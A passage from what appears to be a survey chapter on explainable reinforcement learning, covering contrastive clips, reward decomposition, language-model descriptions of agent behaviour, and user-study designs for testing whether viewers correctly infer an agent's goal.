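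A developer with only one agent can train a second on a rival candidate goal. If both agents are skilled, any state where they act differently helps distinguish the two goals. Finding such states this way is simpler than modelling what a viewer believes, but it requires a separate training run for every rival goal.

### The effort of comparing

A comparison can also make an explanation harder to use. In *(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?*, Narayanan, Lage and Doshi-Velez (2022) asked people to predict an agent's moves in a maze using decision trees (diagrams that lead to an answer through a series of yes-or-no questions). Participants had already memorised a simple rule for how another character, Alice, moved. A complete tree always ended in a move, but a contrastive tree sometimes ended in "same as Alice".

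When complete trees were the same size as the contrastive ones or smaller, people generally answered faster with them or found the questions easier. Contrastive trees gave no significant advantage even when they were much smaller. Forgetting Alice's rule probably wasn't the main problem, since 98% of participants answered a question about it correctly. The method may be even harder for people like the 36 of 87 whom Narayanan and colleagues excluded for failing the practice questions.

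With a pair of clips, viewers can see the other agent's behaviour instead of having to memorise it. But they still have to watch two cars and work out which differences matter, and a pair takes up the space of two ordinary clips. A passenger who will only ride in one car may find it more useful to see one clip of that car at a wide gap and another at a narrow gap than to see two cars at the same gap.

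### Judging an agent after giving it feedback

Comparisons are particularly useful for checking whether an attempt to change an agent's goal has helped. *Assessing Policy Updates* (Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat, 2025) tested this with 280 people. The agent moved around a grid with coloured balls, lava and an exit. It gained 4 points for a blue ball and 2 for a green one, and lost 2 for a red ball, 3 for lava and 0.1 for each step.

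In each of five rounds, participants watched the agent and corrected moves they disagreed with. The system then picked a new policy that agreed with as many of the corrections as possible. It chose from a small set of policies trained beforehand with different preferences about balls and lava, so an update could make the agent better or worse by the participants' scoring rule.

One group learned only that the agent had changed, and had to accept every update. The other three groups saw the old and new policies side by side and chose between them. One of these groups saw the policies on the board where they had given feedback, another on a random board, and the third on the board where the two policies' scores differed most.

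When Solomon and colleagues judged the policies by their average score on 18 boards, participants who saw the board with the largest difference made the most correct choices. The advantage was greatest for harmful updates. Participants who saw this board rejected 72.7% of them, while those who saw the familiar feedback board rejected only 42.0% and so accepted most of them.

The feedback board was more useful for judging performance on that board. When an update helped there, participants who saw the feedback board chose correctly 89.8% of the time, compared with 77.7% for those who saw the board with the largest difference. People can use a familiar situation to check whether the agent responded to their correction, but they need to see a different one to find out what else changed.

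The study did not measure whether the agent came closer to what participants themselves wanted, because they all received the same scoring rule. The system also used this rule to find the board with the largest difference. A real assistant still learning a user's preferences wouldn't have such a rule, although it could look for boards where the policies behaved most differently.

The largest difference can also be unrepresentative. Suppose a new policy scores one point more than the old one on 17 boards and ten points less on the eighteenth. The new policy is better on average, but a viewer who sees only the eighteenth board will probably reject it. Showing a typical board as well would make this mistake less likely.

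### Breaking down the expected reward

A *reward breakdown*, which researchers call reward decomposition, splits the Q-value into a separate one for each source of reward. If C is the set of sources, then

Q(s, a) = Σ Q_c(s, a), summed over every source c in C,

and the agent chooses the action with the highest total. Septon and colleagues build this into the agent's neural network, which shares its early layers but has a separate output for each source.

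The defensive and aggressive cars at the occupied lane show how this helps. Their total Q-values might break down as follows:

| Car and action | Time | Distance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive car merges behind | 3 | 5 | 8 |
| Defensive car cuts in | 6 | −4 | 2 |
| Aggressive car merges behind | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Aggressive car cuts in | 10 | −1 | 9 |

The defensive car merges behind, giving up 3 on time to gain 9 on distance. The aggressive car cuts in, gaining 6 on time and giving up 2 on distance. These differences between actions show the trade-off, while the size of a single number can be misleading. If both actions also brought an expected 50 for staying on the road, that would be by far the largest number in each row but would not affect the choice.

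Septon and colleagues tested reward breakdowns together with HIGHLIGHTS in two domains. On a simulated motorway, four agents earned rewards for speeding up, changing lanes and driving in the right-hand lane. One received 8 for speeding up, 5 for changing lanes and 1 for the right-hand lane; the other three had different priorities. In Ms. Pac-Man, one agent put ordinary pills first, another put power pills first and a third put blue ghosts first.

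After exclusions, 127 people took part in the motorway study and 159 in the Pac-Man study. Each saw either important states or frequently visited ones, with or without a reward breakdown. For each pair of rewards, participants judged which one the agent put first or whether it was indifferent between them. Participants without a breakdown watched short videos, and the rest saw still images beside bar charts because the researchers thought viewers would need time to read the bars.

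The breakdown significantly improved people's answers in both domains, whichever states they saw. Choosing important states rather than frequent ones helped significantly only in Pac-Man, and only when people saw no breakdown. The breakdown was evidently useful enough to outweigh the loss of movement and context, although the study can't show how much more it would have helped alongside videos.

When two priorities were close, the choice of states may still have mattered. The table shows how often participants recognised that the motorway agent with rewards of 8 and 5 put speeding up ahead of changing lanes:

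| States shown | Without breakdown | With breakdown |
|---|---|---|
| Frequent | 18% | 44% |
| Important | 26% | 55% |

The best combination was right only about half the time, compared with 33% for guessing among the three possible answers. The uncertainty ranges for the two groups shown a reward breakdown overlap. In Pac-Man, the best group recognised the preference for blue ghosts over ordinary pills in only 31% of cases.

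The Pac-Man task also favoured the breakdown. Rewards for single objects didn't directly reveal the agents' priorities, because a maze contains far more ordinary pills than power pills or ghosts. Septon and colleagues therefore decided what each agent preferred by watching its Q-values and actions over several games. Participants who saw the bars thus had some of the information the researchers had used to decide the right answers. But they saw bars only for the action the agent chose, so they couldn't check which source of reward had made it better than the alternatives. Septon and colleagues acknowledge that reward breakdowns may have suited their task too well.

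A reward breakdown can show only the sources of reward that its designers defined. The CoinRun agent earned reward only for the coin, yet its value estimates were highest at the wall. A breakdown would list all that expected reward under "coin", and a viewer would probably conclude that the agent was trying to get the coin. Breakdowns are therefore better for showing how an agent trades off known rewards than for discovering a goal that nobody intended.

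### Having a language model describe the agent

With either a comparison or a breakdown, the viewer still has to work out the general pattern. Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir (2025), in *SySLLM*, give this job to a language model. Admoni, Hallak and colleagues (2026), in *From Actions to Words*, extend the method to longer and more complicated tasks. It works in four steps:

1. Run the agent and turn every observation and action into words, such as "locked door ahead, key to the left" and "pick up". In these studies, hand-written rules produced the captions.
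2. Give the language model the captions and the reward collected so far, with a description of the task and instructions to look for recurring behaviour. If there is too much text, the model summarises it in parts and then summarises the summaries.
3. Generate several descriptions and convert each into a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
4. Find the average of these lists, rank the descriptions by their distance from it, and choose the one in the middle of the ranking.

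The last step is a compromise because descriptions near the average tend to be general, while those further away contain more specific details. This step doesn't test whether a description is true, since all the descriptions could repeat the same mistake.

The researchers used GPT-4 Turbo, now an old model, to describe nine agents. Seven moved around small grids with keys, doors, lava or moving obstacles. The other two played Crafter, a survival game in which the player gathers resources and makes tools. GPT-4 Turbo wrote that one agent, which had to unlock a door, turned towards the nearest key or door, and that a short-sighted agent with the same task habitually followed the right-hand wall.

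To check the descriptions, Admoni and colleagues asked six graduate students with experience in reinforcement learning to watch two minutes of each agent's behaviour and write their own summaries. The researchers then split the descriptions and the students' summaries into single claims and compared them, counting a full match as 1 and a partial match as 0.5. They also showed the students any claims the students hadn't made themselves and asked whether these were right.

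Across eight of the agents, the model's descriptions covered 84.0% of what the experts had written, and the experts supported 83.9% of the model's claims (its precision). For one agent, every expert who judged it rejected the model's claim that it frequently checked for walls in its path and nearby. Nobody could see this checking in the videos, although the claim sounds reasonable for an agent that avoids walls.

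### When a fluent description gives the wrong goal

High precision doesn't show that the language model can infer a goal, because the researchers had already told it the task. For the agents that unlocked doors, Admoni and colleagues stated in both the prompt and the experts' instructions that the goal was to maximise reward by opening the door. When the model wrote that the agent's main goal was to find a key and use it on a door, it may have been repeating the prompt, and the experts would have had little reason to object.

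Suppose someone used the method on the CoinRun agent and wrote in the prompt that the goal was to get the coin. The agent's behaviour on the training levels would fit that statement, so the resulting description could be accurate about every jump but wrong about the goal. If the captions mentioned coins and monsters but not the wall, the model would also be unlikely to identify reaching the wall as a possible goal.

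A description that the researchers published in full contains smaller errors. It refers to 70 episodes, but they recorded 50; 70 was the maximum number of steps in an episode. According to the description, the agent also had to move closer to detect distant objects, although the researchers had designed it to see everything in front of it.

In the main test with ordinary viewers, the researchers kept 192 of the 200 participants. Participants watched two minutes of an agent's behaviour, then compared the written description with a video summary made by HIGHLIGHTS-DIV. For understanding the agent's overall behaviour, 75.5% preferred the written description. In a second task, participants received one kind of summary and picked the matching agent from three short videos. They did better than chance with both kinds, with no significant difference between the two, so the preference for text doesn't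 show that it helped people understand the agents better.

In this task, one agent had a wide view, one had a narrow view, and one acted at random. Participants could match summaries by skill and style, so the task also did not test whether they could recognise different goals. For the agent with the narrow view, participants who read the text were significantly more confident but not significantly more accurate.

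Some participants liked the text because it explained why the agent acted as it did, while they felt the video left them to work this out themselves. But the text was also only an interpretation, because the language model's input was captions and rewards, not the agent's Q-values or the workings of its policy. Readers can easily mistake that interpretation for an account of the agent's reasoning.

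Admoni and colleagues suggest pairing each pattern described in the text with clips that show it, which could make unsupported claims easier to spot. For claims about goals, it would also help to leave the intended goal out of the prompt, ask for several candidate goals and show clips of situations that are informative about them.

### Choosing an addition with the access available

A company with only recordings of its delivery robot can't find out what another robot would have done in the same place. A written description is the most practical addition, if someone can caption the recordings reliably. The company should treat the description only as a source of possible goals to check against the recordings, especially if the language model that wrote it knew what the robot was supposed to do.

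If a developer also has a second agent and a simulator that can start both agents from the same state, a more direct test is to find states where the agents choose different actions and watch what happens next. Q-values make these disagreements easier to rank, but they aren't required. This comparison is the best of the additions when the viewer has to choose between two agents, or when a developer can train a second agent to pursue a suspected wrong goal.

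Ordinary Q-values can't be broken down by reward, because each one is a single total. The developer has to either train the agent with a separate output for each kind of reward or run the trained policy many times in simulation and add up each kind separately. The effort is worthwhile if the viewer needs to understand a close trade-off between rewards that the agent is known to pursue. For a passenger, two or three bars next to a paused clip of a merge would probably be enough.

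## Testing whether viewers have learned the goal

To test whether a passenger has learned a car's goal from a summary, researchers must ask her a question she could get wrong, because she may feel sure of the goal and still be mistaken. Gyevnar and Towers argue for such tests in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*. They complain that researchers often call an explanation successful because people rated it highly, without testing whether it helped its intended audience. They would still collect ratings, because someone with a strong but wrong belief about an agent may be worse off than someone who had no explanation.

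### What each test measures

According to Towers and colleagues, most earlier studies asked people to predict an agent's next action. This test is easy to run because researchers only have to look up what the policy does in a few new states. But Gyevnar and Towers warn that people may be able to guess the answers. If a car stays in its lane in 90% of states, a viewer who always answers "stay in lane" will score 90%. A viewer who copies what the car did in similar clips can also do well without thinking about its goal.

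Researchers still test viewers by asking them to predict what the agent will do. *ReShap* (2026) showed participants states from Atari games together with a readable version of the agent's policy, and asked them to work out the next action by hand. They could do this by following the policy, without knowing the agent's goal. *CausalXRL* (2026) instead asked what would happen a few steps later, which gives the agent more time to reveal its goal. Either kind of prediction tests whether a viewer knows the goal only if different goals would lead to different behaviour in the situation shown.

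A more direct test asks viewers to pick the goal from a list. Researchers train one agent for each of several reward functions, describe the goals in words, and ask viewers which one an agent is pursuing. Viewers can sometimes find the answer by ruling out options that sound silly. Adding a rival goal also takes a lot of work, because researchers must train another agent.

Another test is to have viewers rank the sources of reward. Septon and colleagues asked which of two rewards a car prioritised. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes* (2023) used a similar question and paid participants 30 cents for each agent whose preferences they identified correctly. Even if viewers can also answer that the agent is indifferent between the two rewards, random guesses will be right a third of the time. The test also can't reveal a goal missing from the options.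 For example, viewers ranking coins against enemies can't answer that the CoinRun agent is heading for the wall.

Finally, researchers can ask viewers to choose an agent for a purpose, such as which of two self-driving cars to take to the airport in a hurry. This is closest to a decision that people might really face, but the choice depends on more than knowing each agent's goal. A viewer might choose the right car because it looks like the better driver. Another might understand both cars' goals but misjudge which one will arrive first.

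| Test | What it measures | How someone could pass without knowing the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the next action | Whether the viewer can anticipate single moves | Copy a similar clip, or always name the commonest action |
| Pick the goal from a list | Whether the viewer can tell the goal from the alternatives on offer | Rule out implausible alternatives |
| Rank the sources of reward | Whether the viewer knows what the agent puts first | Guess from the rules of the task |
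| Choose an agent for a purpose | Whether the viewer can make a good decision | Pick the more skilful agent |

Gyevnar and Towers describe two further tests. In one, viewers name the agent's next sub-goal, but there is no agreed way to establish the agent's true sub-goal. In the other, viewers say what would have to change for the agent to act differently. This second test would suit the merging car well. A passenger who can say how wide the gap must be before the car merges ahead has understood its trade-off, and a simulator can check her answer.

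### Scoring a viewer's account of the reward

Sanneman and Shah (2021), in *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration*, propose using four tests together. People describe in their own words how the robot makes decisions, pick and weight its reward features from a list that includes some false ones, choose the best of several trajectories, and demonstrate the best behaviour themselves. The first two tests measure how well people understand the reward function, and the other two measure how well they understand the behaviour it leads to. A viewer might pass only the first two, since people can know every weight and still be unable to work out the best plan.

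To score the first two tests, Sanneman and Shah treat both the viewer's answer V and the truth T as sets of features and comparisons between their weights:

score = |V ∩ T| / |V ∪ T|.

A viewer's score is the number of items shared by their answer and the correct answer, divided by the number of different items in the two combined. Suppose a car's reward depends on time and distance, with more weight on distance. The correct answer has three items: time, distance, and "distance outweighs time". One passenger names both features in the right order but adds comfort as a third, least important feature. Her answer has six items, because adding comfort also adds two comparisons. Three of the six are correct, so she scores 0.5. Another passenger names only time and distance but puts them in the wrong order. His answer shares two items with the correct one, out of four different items, so he also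 scores 0.5.

The first passenger would probably predict the car's merges quite well, while the second would get the close ones wrong. Anyone testing a summary of goals should therefore report the comparisons separately from the features.

The formula for demonstrations has a different weakness. If R* is the highest possible reward and R_V is what the viewer's demonstration earns, the score is

1 − (R* − R_V) / R*.

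Dividing the reward for a viewer's demonstration by the best possible reward gives a score of 0.8 if the demonstration earns 8 and the best earns 10. But the reward weights of Huang and colleagues' simulated car were all negative, so its best drive might earn −10. A viewer whose drive earned −20 would then score 2, above the perfect score of 1. To avoid this, we can divide the viewer's shortfall from the best drive by the gap between the best drive and a random one, then subtract the result from 1. If a random drive earned −60, the viewer would score 1 − 10/50, or 0.8.

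### Naming the goals of four Pac-Man agents

Towers and colleagues tested whether 100 people could pick an agent's goal from a list. They trained four Ms. Pac-Man agents with different rewards:

- *Eat dots*: 1 point for each ordinary pellet.
- *Eat energy pills and ghosts*: 1 point for each power pellet and each blue ghost.
- *Survive*: half a point for each time step that the agent stayed alive.
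- *Lose a life*: minus half a point for each time step that the agent stayed alive, so it did best by dying quickly.

Each question showed one moment from the game with an explanation of how one of the agents would act there. Participants chose which of the four goals that agent had and rated their confidence. They answered four questions for each of four types of explanation, which gave 400 answers per type. Random guesses would be right 25% of the time.

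| Explanation | What participants saw | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Video | The agent's play from a similar moment in its training | 53.0% |
| Predicted rewards | Text and a chart of the rewards that the agent expected over the next 40 steps | 34.9% |
| Next action | A written description of the agent's next move | 28.7% |
| Saliency map | An image highlighting what most influenced the agent's next move | 22.5% |

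With videos, 44 people got at least three of their four answers right, compared with about five expected from guessing. With each of the other explanations, between five and nine people did so. The videos therefore helped a large minority of people identify goals consistently, but the other explanations helped hardly anyone do this.

The study had no group without an explanation. Gyevnar and Towers recommend including one to reveal people's biases, but they suggest that a plain description of the next action can sometimes serve instead, so the 28.7% accuracy is a reasonable baseline. The videos raised accuracy by about 24 percentage points over that baseline.

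### Patterns in the wrong answers

With predicted rewards, participants did better than chance largely because of one agent, whose goal was to lose a life. They recognised it 50.5% of the time. It was the only agent with negative rewards, so they could identify it from a minus sign without understanding how it played. They recognised the other three agents about 30% of the time on average.

Even the minus sign helped less than it could have. Someone who understood only this clue would always recognise the losing agent and could rule it out whenever the rewards were positive. They would then guess correctly among the other three goals a third of the time, for an overall accuracy of 50%. Participants scored well below that, so many evidently missed the clue or didn't know how to use it. Towers and colleagues describe this explanation as the most technical of the four.

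With videos, people mostly confused goals that lead to similar play. When the agent was trying to eat dots, more answers named energy pills and ghosts (46) than the correct goal (about 41). An agent that eats dots also runs into energy pills, so a short video may not show which it is trying to eat. When the agent was trying to lose a life, 45 answers were correct, 28 named energy pills and ghosts, and 21 named survival. An agent trying to die quickly and one hunting ghosts may both head towards ghosts, which could explain some of these mistakes.

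Accuracy on a single goal can also be high because people choose that answer often, whatever the agent's goal. Participants who saw videos recognised the agent that ate energy pills and ghosts 69.3% of the time, but they also gave this answer at least 74 times for agents with other goals, so they were right less than half the time when they chose it.

The same thing happened with descriptions of the next action. Participants recognised the surviving agent 46.5% of the time, but they chose "survive" in 144 of 400 answers, and only about a third of those were correct. They chose "eat dots" 111 times, "lose a life" 86 times and "energy pills and ghosts" 59 times. Towers and colleagues suspect that people preferred to believe an agent was trying to survive or eat dots rather than die. The counts only partly support this idea, since people chose eating energy pills and ghosts, which is also an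 ordinary aim, even less often than losing a life.

Saliency maps misled people. The most popular answer was wrong for every agent. For example, people chose "eat dots" most often for the agent whose goal was to lose a life. Towers and colleagues point out that a saliency map works only if what people consider important for a given goal is also what the neural network relies on. A highlighted pellet might look like something the agent is trying to eat, when it could have influenced the agent's move for another reason.

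### Confidence and ease as guides to accuracy

Participants said they were confident or very confident in 859 of their 1,600 answers. Only about 38% of these were correct, compared with about 31% of the others, so confidence was a much weaker sign of accuracy than people probably thought.

How well viewers' confidence predicted their accuracy depended on the type of explanation. With videos, accuracy rose from 48.9% for neutral answers to 60.3% for very confident ones. With descriptions of the next action, only 20.8% of very confident answers were correct, which is below chance, although there were just 48 such answers.

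Ratings of whole explanations were no better as a guide to accuracy. On a scale from 1 to 5, people rated their understanding at 3.56 with videos and 3.50 with descriptions of the next action, even though they were right nearly twice as often with videos. They gave predicted rewards the lowest ratings for confidence, ease and understanding, although this explanation had the second-highest accuracy. The descriptions probably rated almost as well as videos because a plain sentence is easy to understand, even when it leaves out information about the agent's goal.

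Other work has found similar gaps. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), 28 people tried to predict the answers of GPT-4, now an old language model. Its explanations raised their average confidence from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, but their accuracy only from 61.4% to 63.4%. Conversely, in *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025), a new kind of summary helped people answer questions about how several agents coordinated, but participants rated it only slightly more complete than the old kind and no better in other ways.

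The Pac-Man study can't show how well a summary of goals would work, because each explanation concerned a single moment. The videos were the most like clips in a summary, but the method selected them because they resembled that moment, without considering whether agents with other goals would have acted differently. A few clips chosen to distinguish eating dots from hunting ghosts might have prevented the most common confusion. Towers and colleagues also acknowledge that their agents sometimes pursued their own goals badly, which may have led people to the wrong answer.

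### Picking the objects that matter to an agent

In *GANterfactual-RL*, Huber, Demmler and colleagues (2023) tested whether participants understood an agent's goal by asking which objects mattered most to its strategy. They trained three Ms. Pac-Man agents. One got the most reward for eating a blue ghost, one got reward only for eating power pills, and one got a point for each step in which ghosts didn't kill it. Participants saw five important states for each agent, selected by HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, and chose up to two objects.

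One group saw only the original states. Two other groups also saw an altered version of each state, meant to make the agent choose a different move. For example, if the agent avoids a pill while a ghost is near but goes straight for it once the ghost has gone, a viewer can infer that the agent avoided the pill because of the ghost. One of these two groups saw altered states made by an older method, and the other saw ones made by the new method, GANterfactual-RL, which trains a neural network to turn states that lead to one action into states that lead to another.

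Participants earned one point for each agent if they picked the right object and no wrong ones. Picking Pac-Man itself made no difference. The average scores out of 3 were:

| What participants saw | People | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Important states only | 30 | 0.80 |
| States with images from the older method | 28 | 1.18 |
| States with images from GANterfactual-RL | 23 | 1.65 |

People scored significantly higher with the new method than with the important states alone (p = 0.001) or the older method (p = 0.038), but the scores were still low. A person who answered "power pills" for all three agents would have scored 1 without seeing any examples, and people who saw only the important states averaged less than 1.

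The scoring may have understated what people knew. The first agent had to eat power pills before it could eat blue ghosts, so someone who picked both objects understood its strategy well but scored nothing. The exclusions may also have removed more inattentive people from one group than from the other. The researchers excluded seven of the 30 people who saw the new method's images and none of those who saw only the states. One reason for exclusion was never looking at the altered images, which the states-only group didn't have.

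The new images changed the Pac-Man agents' moves as intended in only 46% to 59% of tests, compared with 20% to 28% for the older method. About half of the new images might therefore have given viewers a false reason for the agent's behaviour. Better images could help viewers more, but the study didn't test this.

Participants then chose which agent they would have play for them if they wanted to score more points, and which if they wanted to survive longer. The altered images made no significant difference to these choices. The agent that avoided ghosts survived for 6,490 steps on average but scored 944 points, while the agent that hunted blue ghosts survived for 708 steps and scored 2,036. Huber and colleagues note that people often expect an agent that survives longer to score more, so knowing the agents' goals wasn't always enough to choose the right one.

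The altered images from the new method helped people understand the agents, but those people were no more satisfied with the explanations they were given than people who saw only the states. If anything, they were less satisfied, and some complained of visual flaws in the images.

### A test for summaries of goals

To test whether a summary shows a car's goal, researchers could combine the better features of these studies. For example, to find out whether viewers can recognise a car that balances time against distance, they need plausible rival goals as answer options, such as putting time first or distance first. The best way to find these is to show some clips to a few people beforehand and ask them to describe the car's goal in their own words. If nobody in a pilot test chooses one of four options, the question effectively has only three.

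One goal on the list should be counterintuitive, such as getting as close as possible to other vehicles, to test whether viewers notice an unexpected goal or just pick the most sensible one. Some viewers should watch a car that has this goal, and nothing superficial should give it away, as the minus sign did in the Pac-Man study. Each goal should be the right answer equally often, so that favouring one answer can't raise a viewer's average score. Viewers shouldn't know this, or they could work out the last answer by elimination.

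The researchers also have to check each car's behaviour before they decide which answer is right. If they trained a car to balance time and distance but it learned to put time first, a viewer who says "time first" is correct.

After choosing a goal, viewers should predict what the car will do in new situations, including some where copying the clips would give the wrong answer. If every merging clip shows the car merging ahead at a wide gap, the test should include a narrow gap, where the car merges behind. A viewer who names the right goal but predicts the narrow-gap merge incorrectly may not know how to apply that goal. If a viewer predicts it correctly but names the wrong goal, they may have learned a useful rule about gaps.

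The comparison group should see the same number of *random clips*, of the same length. Several random sets are better than one. Septon and colleagues made ten for their motorway study and five for Pac-Man. A third group that sees no clips would show which goal people assume at the start. Without it, researchers could mistake a popular assumption for something viewers learned.

The test should also include a separate question about the car's competence, such as how often it will have to brake hard to avoid a collision. *RACCER* (2023) similarly tested people's understanding of an agent's behaviour and of its preferences in separate parts of its study. It would be even better to train a skilled and a clumsy car for each goal. If viewers recognise the balanced goal in the skilled car but think the clumsy one puts time first, the summary has led them to mistake poor control for a different goal.

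Finally, researchers should *score confidence against correctness*. Instead of rating their confidence from 1 to 5, viewers can divide 100% among the four goals. The Brier score, a standard measure for forecasts, then adds up the squared errors:

B = Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²,

where pᵢ is the probability that the viewer gives goal i, and oᵢ is 1 for the right goal and 0 for the others. Lower scores are better. A viewer who is certain and right scores 0, one who is certain and wrong scores 2, and one who gives every goal 25% scores 0.75.

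Suppose a viewer always gives 70% to the goal she thinks most likely and 10% to each of the other three. She scores 0.12 when she is right and 1.32 when she is wrong, where lower is better. If she is right 38% of the time, like the confident participants in the Pac-Man study, she averages about 0.86, which is worse than if she had given each goal 25%. The driving study's rule doesn't discourage overconfidence in this way. It added a person's confidence to her score when she was right and subtracted it when she was wrong, so someone who thinks she has a 60% chance of being right does best by claiming to be completely sure.

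### How many viewers the test needs

Suppose researchers expect 25% of viewers to name the right goal after random clips and 35% after clips chosen to show it. If each person answers one question, the number needed in each group is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the two expected accuracies. The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, and the 0.84 gives the study an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. Huber and colleagues planned their study with the same two percentages. Filling in the numbers gives

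n = 7.84 × (0.35 × 0.65 + 0.25 × 0.75) / 0.10² ≈ 326,

or 652 people in all. Telling 35% from a fixed chance level of 25% takes only about 157 answers, because there is no second group to measure. But that would show only that viewers did better than guessing, and random clips might have helped them just as much.

Asking each person several questions reduces the number of people needed, but doubling the questions doesn't halve the number of people, because someone who gets one answer right is more likely to get the next one right. If each person answers m questions and the correlation between one person's answers is ρ, the researchers need 1 + (m − 1)ρ times as many answers as they would if each person answered only one question. With four questions and a correlation of 0.1, they need 1.3 × 326, or about 424, answers per group, which takes 106 people. With a correlation of 0.3, they need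 155 people per group. The researchers can get a rough estimate of the correlation from a pilot test.

Detecting smaller differences takes many more people. Telling 30% from 25% would take about 1,247 people per group if each person answered one question. Huber and colleagues aimed for groups of 28 because they expected a medium-sized difference in total scores. With a single question about the goal, groups of that size could reliably detect only a rise from 25% to about 60%, so a useful set of clips could easily appear to make no difference.
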